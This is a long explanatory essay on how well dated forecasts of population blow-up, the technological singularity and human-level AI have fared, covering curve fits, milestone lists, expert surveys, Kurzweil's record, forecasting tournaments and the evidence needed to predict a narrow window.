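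The Friday has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. This does not strictly refute the article, because the prediction of infinity in its subtitle applied only if the population grew as it had in the previous two thousand years. That condition had failed decades earlier, but the failure took a long time to show. The table compares the published formula with the real population, in billions. The real figures up to 1987 come from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001), and the later ones are United Nations estimates.

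| Year | Formula | Real population | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 7 per cent too low |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 12 per cent too low |
| 1987 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 7 per cent too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 13 per cent too high |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 56 per cent too high |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 | Nearly 12 times too high |

For forty years the formula was about as accurate as one could ask of a long-range forecast, and for most of that time the actual population was higher than it predicted. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 *Science* piece, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, put the population ahead of schedule even in 1994, halfway to the predicted date, although the published formula gives almost the actual population for that year. When Willms added the data up to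 2010, they no longer supported the model.

The growth rate fell below the formula's curve well before the population total did. The formula requires growth of 1.7 per cent a year in 1970, 2.1 per cent in 1980 and 3.7 per cent in 2000. According to Johansen and Sornette, the real rate peaked at 2.1 per cent in 1970 and then declined, so it was below the required rate by 1980. That was about twenty years before the table shows the formula's total clearly exceeding the real one. Growth in the 1960s had been faster than the formula required, so the slowdown took longer to show in the totals. This lag also explains why writers date the failure so differently. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) has population growth decelerating from around 1963, while *End of the world in 2026?*, which compares the totals, has doomsday "averted" sometime around 2000.

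### What changed in the 1960s

The feedback behind the old curve is that more people have more ideas, and the better technology that results feeds more people, who have still more ideas. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, gives this as the usual explanation of hyperbolic population growth, under the slogan "the more people, the more inventors".

The blogger Scott Alexander explained in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019) how the loop ended. For most of history, populations grew as societies became richer, but in the middle of the twentieth century, people who grew richer began to have fewer children. Technology continued to improve, but it no longer produced a proportionate increase in inventors, so growth stopped accelerating. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* finds that world output also left its hyperbolic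 path from around 1950 and later grew exponentially.

Most of the slowdown in population growth happened without deliberate control, which von Foerster and colleagues had thought would be extraordinarily difficult. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), the physicist Theodore Modis points out that only China, with a fifth of the world's people, imposed birth control nationwide by law. He thinks rising living standards mainly gave people things they would rather do than have children. The 24 population estimates could not have shown this, because they contain no information about why parents want children.

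Alexander suggested that AI might restore the loop, because money could then buy researchers directly, without waiting for people to be born and educated. If so, hyperbolic growth could return. But no one could read the date off the old curve, because its data come from centuries when only people did research.

### The same history, other dates

Johansen and Sornette repeated the exercise with population data up to 1998, estimates of world output and several stock-market indices. They first fixed T and checked how well the curve matched the population. Moving T from 2030 to 2050 improved the match for recent times and worsened it for early ones. When they instead estimated T from the data, they got 2078 for the population, 2068 for the Dow Jones share index and 2067 for the S&P. They then added waves to the curve that become shorter as T approaches, a pattern they had found in records of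 stock-market crashes and breaking materials. This version had two solutions for the population, 2056 and 2079.

Finally they fitted the wavy curve to eight versions of the population data, dropping points from one end or the other or adding a recent one. Seven versions were compatible with T = 2052 ± 10, and the one that stopped in 1970 differed markedly. The ten-year margin reflects small changes in the data but not changes in the formula, which had moved the date by more than twenty years on the same data.

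They knew that population growth had slowed since 1970, and took this as a sign that the transition had begun. Friction and limited size round off mathematical infinities in real systems, they argued, and eighty years is only 4 per cent of the two thousand they had studied. That is a reasonable defence of the general pattern, but it gives up most of the date. A change of regime that begins in 1970 and has its centre in 2052 is compatible with a great many histories in between. Their curve for the Dow Jones was easier to check. It reached 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018 to 2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index did not close above 36,000 until November 2021, and it was still far below 100,000 in 2026. (Johansen and Sornette had advised taking the extrapolation nearer to T with a "hand-full of salt".)

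An example shows why T changes easily. Suppose an index of technology stood at 100 in 2000 and 200 in 2025, and that it grows hyperbolically with k = 1. Then 1/N falls in a straight line. It halves in the first 25 years and reaches zero 25 years later, so T is 2050. Slightly different measurements or assumptions give other dates.

| Data | k | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in 2000, 200 in 2025 | 1 | 2050.0 |
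| 100 in 2000, 210 in 2025 | 1 | 2047.7 |
| 100 in 2000, 190 in 2025 | 1 | 2052.8 |
| 105 in 2000, 190 in 2025 | 1 | 2055.9 |
| 60 in 1950, 200 in 2025 | 1 | 2057.1 |
| 100 in 2000, 200 in 2025 | 2 | 2033.3 |
| 100 in 2000, 200 in 2025 | ½ | 2085.4 |

An error of 5 per cent in one figure moves the date by two or three years, and errors in both can move it by nearly six. Using a different starting year moves it by seven. The choice of k moves it by half a century, and two measurements give no information about k. People who extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete have to make the same kind of choice.

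More measurements would help only to a limited extent. Johansen and Sornette remark that all the population figures for past centuries come from some kind of statistical model, so a smooth curve fitted to them may partly reflect the curves those models assumed. Von Foerster's estimates also fit a much later date. *End of the world in 2026?* says that moving doomsday to about 2100, with an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, gives "a reasonably nice fit".

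One could quote the dates in the example to the day. A reading of 210 in 2025 gives 23 September 2047, and a reading of 211 gives 10 July 2047. But nobody can measure technology to within half a per cent, so the day and month come only from the arithmetic.

Replacing the hyperbola with a curve that levels off does not solve the problem. Modis argues that growth in nature follows an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling. By his figures, an S-curve differs from an exponential by 15 per cent only once it has reached about 13 per cent of its ceiling, so early data can't show where the ceiling is. In his fits, world population from 1900 to 2009 follows an S-curve that is already flattening, but his fit to the years 0 to 2000 gives a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, which he admits seems absurd. He also concluded that internet use in the United States had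 reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but it is now above 90 per cent.

### Counting turning points

Other forecasters have fitted the curve to history as a whole. They list major turning points and measure the speed of change as 1 divided by the number of years from one to the next. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov listed twenty, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. By his reckoning, each interval was about 2.67 times shorter than the one before, and their length reached zero in 2004.

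Korotayev, a Russian scholar of long-run history, fitted a hyperbola to Panov's list and got 2027. The same method gave 2029 for a list of 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet, that Modis had compiled and Kurzweil had used in *The Singularity Is Near*. Kurzweil had called the pattern in this list exponential, but Korotayev showed that a hyperbola fits it far better. In both cases the hyperbola accounted for 99.9 per cent of the variation. Panov and Modis had worked independently, with no source in common, and von Foerster's population curve also pointed to 2027. Korotayev had serious doubts about how both men chose and dated their events, but says this agreement persuaded him to take the lists seriously.

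The agreement is less impressive on a closer look. Korotayev's formula for Modis's list implies that the time from each milestone to the blow-up is about 2.05 times the wait for the next milestone, so each milestone gives its own blow-up date. The industrial revolution, which the list places in 1775, came 125 years before the next milestone and gives 2032. Modern physics, in 1900, gives 2003. The transistor and the structure of DNA, in 1950, give 2042, while the Renaissance gives 2106. The fit can still be 99.9 per cent despite this scatter because a few decades hardly show on a list that stretches over ten billion years.

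Both lists would also be expected to point to a singularity soon after 2000 because people know the recent past in more detail and find more turning points in it. A historian in 1900 would probably have included railways, the telegraph and electric light, and would have got a date early in the twentieth century. Panov and Modis shared no sources, but they looked back from the same period. The date also depends on the method, since Panov got 2004 from his list and Korotayev got 2027 from the same list.

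In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) accuses Kurzweil and his followers of neglecting precise definitions, checks on the data and estimates of uncertainty. The objection is especially strong for milestones, because the person who fits the curve also chooses the points. It also applies to Modis's own list. He explains that his dates generally average a cluster of events, and one cluster combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane. Splitting that cluster in two would make history appear to speed up around 1900.

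Modis later found, in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, that an exponential trend would have brought new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018. He saw none, and took this as support for his S-curve, which puts the next milestone at around 2033. But the same objection applies to him, since someone else might count the smartphone, or the 2017 neural-network design on which modern language models are based, as a milestone and conclude that the exponential trend had held.

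Korotayev does not expect an explosion either. He reads the blow-up date as a turning point after which development slows, and thinks the slowing began decades before that date, as it did with population. Technology Networks' interview *Have Technological Advances Peaked?* contains another version of this view. The interviewee places one singularity in 2018, when a deceleration begins, and a second in 2106, give or take twenty or thirty years.

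### Letting chance into the model

Fitting a curve with a single blow-up date assumes that every departure from the curve is measurement error. But growth also depends on luck, and the effects of luck accumulate. A lucky century makes the world richer, and if richer worlds grow faster, it also speeds up growth in the next century. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) models people combining existing goods into new ones at random, so the time to infinity has an average and a spread.

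David Roodman, then a senior adviser at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied this idea to economic history and described the work for general readers in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). His model covers gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, since 10,000 BCE. The size of the economy at each moment determines its expected growth, to which the model adds random variation. The fitted model gives probabilities for future paths, and therefore for blow-up dates. According to Roodman, the model makes an explosion essentially inevitable, with an even chance that it comes by 2047.

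Most of the historical figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions, though only about one in five should fall so near the middle if the model is well calibrated. The likely reason is that the ancient figures are reconstructions and much smoother than the real past. The surge of growth in the nineteenth century and the steadiness of growth in recent decades were both unexpected under the model. The recent steadiness matters more for the date, because the median of 2047 allows for chance setbacks under the old rule of growth but not for a change in the rule itself, such as the one that occurred for population.

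Roodman does not present 2047 as a forecast to plan around. In his July 2020 draft, he concludes that the good fit suggests the human system is unstable more than it suggests the system is destined to rise, and he allows that it could collapse instead. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, keeps the median year of 2047 and contrasts it with the conventional expectation that growth will settle at 2.5 per cent a year or less. He argues that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. This is a good reason not to assume that the calm of the last few decades is permanent, but separate tests are needed to tell whether the economy has begun to accelerate again.

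### A Tuesday in 2034

The most precise date comes from a half-joking blog post, *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, 2026). Pedersen fitted hyperbolas to five indicators of AI progress and obtained 18 July 2034, with a countdown to the millisecond. He calls the exercise "unhinged", but his account of what went wrong is more careful than many serious forecasts.

His indicators were scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the amount of AI-generated text a dollar buys, the gaps between major releases, the share of code AI writes, and the number of research papers on "emergent" behaviour over the previous twelve months. He first looked for the single T that best fit all five. The best T was always infinitely far away, because a hyperbola with a distant blow-up date is almost a straight line, and straight lines fit most of the data. Any date he reported would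 only have been the latest one he had the computer try.

So he checked separately whether each indicator's fit was best at some finite T and worse on either side. Only the count of papers passed. When he left it out, the date jumped to the edge of the search range, while leaving out any other indicator changed nothing. The share of code could not have contributed because it had only two data points, and for any given T a hyperbola can pass through two points.

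Pedersen concludes that the accelerating quantity is human attention, and that the date is really when research on emergence "goes vertical". He does not know whether researchers' excitement is ahead of or behind progress, and expects the curve to bend before 2034, because either the excitement will level off or something new will happen. His selection rule is also a problem, because someone who tries enough noisy indicators and keeps only those that curve towards a date will nearly always have a date to report.

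His other conclusion, that machines are improving at a constant rate, is weaker. He took the logarithm of the amount of text a dollar buys before fitting it, so a straight line there means exponential growth. Exam scores can't rise past 100 per cent, so they would flatten even if the systems taking the exams were improving faster than ever.

Soon after Pedersen published the post, a reader found that three of the exam scores were wrong. Pedersen corrected them and reran the calculation. The date stayed the same to the millisecond because the exam scores had no influence on it.

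## How accurate have dated forecasts about AI been overall?

Several people have collected AI forecasts in bulk, which is fairer than quoting a few, since selected quotes can make forecasters look either foolish or prescient. Their results depend a great deal on which predictions they counted and who graded them.

### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a database of 257 predictions about AI, going back to 1950, that two researchers had assembled for the Singularity Institute. Only 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. The rest included plans for building AI and arguments that nobody could.

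To compare the 95 predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He used the midpoint if a forecaster gave a range, the year given a 50 per cent probability if there was one, and the median member's date for a group of experts. He didn't adjust the dates of predictions about AI below or far above human level, since the two kinds were about equally common. Phrases such as "within thirty years" required a judgement call. If someone said that in 1993, the predicted year is 2008 if the phrase means a range and 2023 if it means a deadline.

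The resulting dates varied widely. Gaps of fifty years were common, and seven predictions were for dates after 2100. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were not predicting well. This is reasonable, because when dates differ this much, at most a few can be close to the truth.

However, they could not measure accuracy directly. They counted 15 failed predictions, and most of the others had not come due. Until human-level AI exists, a dated forecast of it can be shown wrong once its date passes, but it cannot be shown right. A count made before then can therefore identify only forecasts that were too early. If someone builds human-level AI in 2030, for example, a forecast of 2150 will prove far too late, but no count made before 2030 could have shown that.

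Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular beliefs about forecasters. One is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Among 55 predictions by people whose lifespan they could estimate, only 12 put AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of an edited version of the same data, found practically no correlation (−0.017) between a forecaster's age and the predicted wait. If the belief were true, older forecasters would have predicted much shorter waits.

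The other belief is that researchers always predict AI is about twenty years away, which is soon enough to make their work sound important and late enough to spare them embarrassment. The data gave this some support, as 34 of the 95 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, but Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence. The pattern may also have a less cynical explanation. If AI had a 3.4 per cent chance of arriving in any given year, the date by which it had even odds of arriving would always be twenty years ahead, however long people had waited. A forecaster could then honestly repeat "twenty years" for a whole career, but only if they believed that the research done in the meantime had brought AI no closer.

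### The wrong column

The best-known finding in the 2012 paper, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise, but did have one called "expert authority", which recorded how people had arrived at their dates. The number of predictions with that label, 62, matched the number of supposed experts in the paper. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument could therefore be counted among the 33 "non-experts". Brad Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article contained the quotation that Minsky denied, was counted as an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil appeared in both groups.

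Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title and pointed out that Grace could find the error only because he and Armstrong had published their data. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) had already repeated the claim.

AI Impacts also sorted the forecasters by occupation. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for researchers working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. Armstrong redid his own chart with the new groups and found that 54 per cent of the AGI researchers' predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 47 per cent for futurists. The tendency to predict "about twenty years" was therefore found mainly among AGI researchers and futurists. These differences don't show which group is more accurate. People who expect AGI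 soon have more reason to work on it, so the field may attract optimists rather than give them better information. The groups were also small, with 13 AGI researchers and 16 other AI researchers.

AI Impacts also reduced the 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few missing predictions. It replaced Armstrong's single year with two: the last year in which a forecaster implied that AI was still unlikely, and the first by which they implied that it was likely. Armstrong's midpoint rule could put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same. The new medians were 2033 and 2037, compared with Armstrong's 2030, so the typical date did not depend much on the method.

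The two analyses disagree more seriously about what failed predictions show about later ones. Armstrong and Sotala found that the 15 failed predictions had much the same spread of waiting times as the whole collection, and inferred that newer forecasters were probably making the same mistakes. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects this inference because predictions with short waiting times fail first. Suppose that in each of the years 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, three predictions from 1980, two from 1990 and one from 2000 have failed. These six have an average waiting time of under 17 years, although the average for each year's forecasters was 20. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter waiting times than the full set. If they don't, the later forecasters must have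 been making different predictions from the earlier ones.

Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar waits between the prediction and the predicted date, which is evidence against the newer ones if the older methods were bad. The six from before 1980 were unusually optimistic, all with waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years. But this early optimism may have been typical only of people who made public statements. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed 63 of his colleagues in the early 1970s, their median was fifty years, although his form seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty. In later surveys, too, people often gave dates about a decade later than similar people gave in public statements, so a collection of such statements will make the field look more optimistic than it is.

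### Misses without a denominator

This is one reason to be careful with catalogues of failed predictions. A more basic reason is that a count of misses alone doesn't give a failure rate. Keenable's tally of missed AI deadlines has 44 entries, but it doesn't include the total number of deadlines that had come due by then. The failure rate would be 88 per cent if that total were 50 and 10 per cent if it were 440. A longer list would not help, because a patient compiler can find more misses whether the rate is high or low.

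Such a list is still good evidence that confident people can be wrong, and it can show how they were wrong, for instance by always being early. But people who compile these lists have little reason to include someone who underestimated progress, such as by saying in 2015 that computers would not write decent essays by 2025. Similarly, fans who collect a forecaster's successes have little reason to record the failures.

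To calculate an accuracy rate, someone has to choose the list of predictions before looking at the outcomes. Kurzweil made this possible by publishing his predictions in batches, with dates.

### Grading Kurzweil

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described daily life in 2009, 2019 and later decades. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (2010) reports that he judged 89 of his 108 predictions for 2009 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning that they would come true within a few years. He called three partially correct, said two were about ten years off, and admitted that one was wrong, though he said it was a joke. The more famous figure of 86 per cent comes from a longer list of 147 predictions, with 115 rated correct and 12 essentially correct.

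Other graders disagreed with Kurzweil, and with one another. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Armstrong split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. According to a companion post on the method, nine people rated the statements, each in a different random order. A second group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia, rated the predictions more harshly. Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers and 105 statements, with results reported in Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. The programmer Dan Luu graded the Wikipedia list of predictions that people cite for the 86 per cent figure.

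| Grader | Predictions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94 per cent |
| Kurzweil | 147 | 86 per cent |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 statements for 2009 | 42 per cent true or weakly true |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same 172 | 30 per cent true or weakly true |
| Armstrong's later volunteers | 105 statements for 2019 | 24 per cent true or weakly true |
| Luu | The Wikipedia list | 7 per cent |

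Some of the spread comes from differences between the lists. But the first, third and fourth rows all cover the same book's predictions for the same year, and their scores range from 30 to 94 per cent.

Kurzweil predicted that by 2009, displays built into eyeglasses would project images into people's eyes. He counts this as correct because some such displays existed, and he had not written that they would be common. A grader who took the prediction to mean that many people would use them would mark it false. Kurzweil did write that three-dimensional computer chips would be common, and he defended this by claiming that many chips, if not most, were three-dimensional by then. IEEE Spectrum cites a forecast from a 2008 market survey that such chips would make up only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and about 6 per cent of the rest of the chip market.

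He also told an audience in 2005 that "by 2010 computers will disappear" because they would be embedded in clothing and surroundings. Taken literally, this was wrong. It was right if he meant that phones and other small devices would take over much of what computers did, but IEEE Spectrum points out that such phones were already on sale when he spoke. One grader may therefore record a miss, another a hit, and a third may not count it as a prediction.

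Scores also depend on how the grader divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though most local roads would still be conventional. Counted as two predictions, this scores one out of two, because the first was false and the second true, but as a single prediction about where intelligent roads would be, it scores zero. A commenter on Armstrong's post described a similar problem with predictions that depend on one another. If three predictions depend on a fourth, Kurzweil can claim four hits when all of them come true, but he might count only one miss when the fourth fails and the others fail as a result.

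Even a score that everyone accepted would be hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Armstrong thought that 30 per cent was far better than chance for statements this specific, and he and his co-authors called Kurzweil's predictions "surprisingly good", while judging his self-assessment very inaccurate. But nobody can calculate the chance rate. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100 per cent, explaining that Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and bet against people who had made rash ones. That score doesn't show that Caplan sees further into the future than others, because his method is excellent for winning bets but anyone using it would have missed nearly everything surprising that happened in AI.

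Kurzweil's wrong predictions tended to expect change too soon. Assessors were especially critical of his prediction that convincing virtual reality would be everywhere by 2019. In 2001 he predicted that within ten years, medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year. By 2016 he had moved that date to about 2029, a delay of about 18 years in 15. Luu blames a habit of rounding figures up to fit an accelerating curve. He did better on software. One commenter on the 2009 results noted that several of his predictions about speech recognition and machine translation came true in the last few years before 2020, which trends visible in 1999 would not have suggested. His record on software is probably more relevant to his forecast of human-level AI in 2029 than his predictions about eyeglasses are.

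### Too late as well as too early

Forecasting tournaments use a fixed list of questions and collect answers as probabilities, which prevents most disputes about grading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants were experts in various fields and superforecasters, people with proven records of accurate forecasting. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's questions were known.

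Both groups had underestimated the pace of AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that occurred, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The first three rows cover tests for language models. The last covers gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems achieved this in July 2025.

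| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3 per cent | 21.4 per cent |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 7.2 per cent | 25 per cent |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1 per cent | 43.5 per cent |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3 per cent | 8.6 per cent |

Four surprises of this kind are harder to dismiss than one. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been about 3 in 100,000 by the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 by the experts'. But the same advances in language models drove all four, so it would be fairer to say that the forecasters made one large mistake about the speed of progress than four separate ones.

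The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and the experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was sixty times the real amount. Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters did about as well as the experts, but individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of everybody's answers improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the formula that extended the trend.

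In 2022 the superforecasters gave a 1 per cent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, and the experts gave 9 per cent. These probabilities may well be too low, since both groups underestimated the next three years of progress. However, the four outcomes they underestimated were all test results, and a system can win a mathematics medal long before it can run a laboratory. The institute also found no link between participants' short-run accuracy and their views on humanity's long-term risks, so its data don't show which group's distant forecasts deserve more trust.

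At the start of 2025, a self-selected group of forecasters predicted how AI would do that year. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their combined forecast was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Their accuracy on test scores does little to show whether their early dates for human-level AI are right, because someone who expected such machines in 2050 could have predicted the same scores for 2025.

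### The scenario that did well

The most celebrated success is Daniel Kokotajlo's essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote it as a history of the next five years and did not attach probabilities to the details. He expected growing excitement about chatbots through 2023, American limits on chip exports to China, and a shift from simply making models larger to letting them work longer, in teams with other models, before they answered. He wrote that the age of the AI assistant would have arrived by 2026.

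Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, went through the essay with its author and called it "frighteningly accurate". *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) is more systematic. It extracts 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judges 19 totally correct, nine ambiguous or partly correct and seven totally wrong. (The post's total row gives eight and six, but the yearly figures add up to nine and seven.) The totally correct share fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024, as one would expect when predictions reach further ahead. One person did the grading in about an hour, largely by intuition, so, given the Kurzweil scores, the numbers are best read as approximate.

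Kokotajlo was most accurate about what the technology would do and least accurate about how institutions would use it. He expected a flood of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate systems for rival political camps, and he concedes he basically got this wrong. He also overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. Some events came earlier than he expected. Scott Alexander, who worked with him on the later AI 2027 scenario, notes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the export limits arrived in late 2022 instead of mid-2024, and that AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. Kokotajlo also predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026, and puts the real number in the billions.

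This is impressive, and much better than the catalogues of misses would lead one to expect. But it is a single case that became famous because it succeeded. Nobody knows how many other people sketched the next five years of AI in 2021 and got them wrong, so the essay, like a list of failures, can't show how often such forecasts are right. His next scenario, AI 2027, has so far predicted faster progress than has occurred. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts measured progress in 2025 at about 65 per cent of the pace the scenario described.

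### Medians on the move

The largest body of expert opinion is a series of surveys in which AI Impacts asks researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. AI Impacts defines HLMI as AI that can do every task unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which each survey put the chance of HLMI at 50 per cent.

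| Survey | Median year for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The predicted wait in these surveys has shortened, contrary to the old joke that AI is always twenty years away. Between 2016 and 2022 the predicted date hardly moved, so the wait shortened as time passed. The date then moved twelve years earlier between two surveys a year apart, one before the release of ChatGPT and one after. The crowd forecast on Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict future events, also moved much earlier in the first half of the 2020s.

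The change shows that many researchers came to think their earlier dates were too late, but whether they were is still unknown, because HLMI has not arrived and could still come in 2061, or never. Good forecasters should be about as likely to revise their forecasts in one direction as the other, so a run of revisions towards earlier dates suggests that respondents had been too slow to react to new evidence. But respondents who overreacted to an exciting product would have produced the same pattern. The tournament results favour the first explanation, since forecasters there were measurably too slow, but those results can't show how far the dates should have moved.

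Aggregate forecasts also depend on who takes part. For the latest survey, AI Impacts contacted nearly 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues, and about 10 per cent replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about AI's capabilities. On Metaculus, people can join, leave or change their forecasts at any time, so the median may move even if no one changes their mind.

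Even the meaning of a survey's percentages can be unclear. The Forecasting Research Institute asked a standing panel of experts which of several scenarios AI would most resemble in 2030. It first reported the answers as if the average expert had given the "rapid" scenario a 23 per cent chance. A reader commenting on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) objected that the experts had estimated what share of the panel would pick that scenario in 2030, not its probability. The institute corrected its wording.

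The biggest reason for caution is that respondents to the AI Impacts surveys give very different dates depending on which of two related questions they answer. One is about HLMI, and the other is about when it will be possible to automate every occupation. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. In the December 2024 survey it was 2098, which is 56 years later, and the researchers do not know why the gap is so large. In 2023 the gap was 69 years. The 2024 gap is almost three times the 19 years by which the HLMI median moved between 2016 and 2024.

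## Why do narrow windows usually miss?

A forecaster who understands a subject well can still miss a narrow window, because confidence in one requires very strong evidence. Suppose she is certain that a singularity will come within twenty years but has no reason to think any part of that period more likely than another. She should give each year a probability of 5 per cent and each of the 1,044 weeks about 0.1 per cent. She would have to learn something remarkable to be 90 per cent confident in one particular week.

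Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, gives the strength of evidence needed to support a narrow window. It multiplies the odds of a claim by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Raising the probability that the event will come in a particular week from 0.1 per cent to 90 per cent means raising the odds from 1:999 to 9:1. The evidence must therefore be about 9,000 times more likely if the event is coming that week than if it is not.

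| Window | Probability before the evidence | Likelihood ratio needed for 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 50 per cent | 9 |
| One year | 5 per cent | 171 |
| One month | 0.4 per cent | About 2,200 |
| One week | 0.1 per cent | About 9,000 |

A medical test that detects 99 per cent of cases and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of healthy people has a likelihood ratio of 99. Two positive results from such tests would have a combined ratio just above 9,000, provided that the tests go wrong for unrelated reasons. Starting with a less even spread of probability lowers the required ratio only somewhat. Someone who already gives 2027 a 25 per cent chance still needs a ratio of about 1,900 for a single week of that year.

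Evidence about AI is much weaker than astronomers' evidence about eclipses because it hardly distinguishes one week from the next. A steep trend in test scores, or a confident statement from the head of a company, is almost as likely if the singularity comes in June as if it comes in July. Such evidence can make the singularity more likely in the next few years and less likely in the 2040s, but it raises the probability of hundreds of weeks together. Even proof that the singularity would come within two years would give each week an average probability of only about 1 per cent. To single out a week, a forecaster would probably need to watch an AI system that was already redesigning itself and finishing each round on a measured schedule.

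Even a one-year window requires great accuracy. If a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, a one-year window centred on her best guess will contain the event nine times in ten only if the standard deviation of her errors is under four months. A one-week window would require a standard deviation of about two days.

### A small error in the rate

Many current forecasts start from AI's time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates it by giving models tasks that people have also attempted. A forecaster can then count the doublings between today's horizon and one long enough for the predicted event, and multiply that number by the doubling time.

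Suppose the distance is six doublings, enough to go from tasks of one working week to tasks of 64. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Its earlier estimate, for the period since 2019, was about seven months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) replaced an estimate of 5.5 months with 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's figure was about 3.6 months by November.

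| Doubling time | Time for six doublings | Date reached from 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 18 months | May 2028 |
| 3.6 months | 22 months | September 2028 |
| 4 months | 24 months | December 2028 |
| 5.5 months | 33 months | September 2029 |
| 7 months | 42 months | June 2030 |

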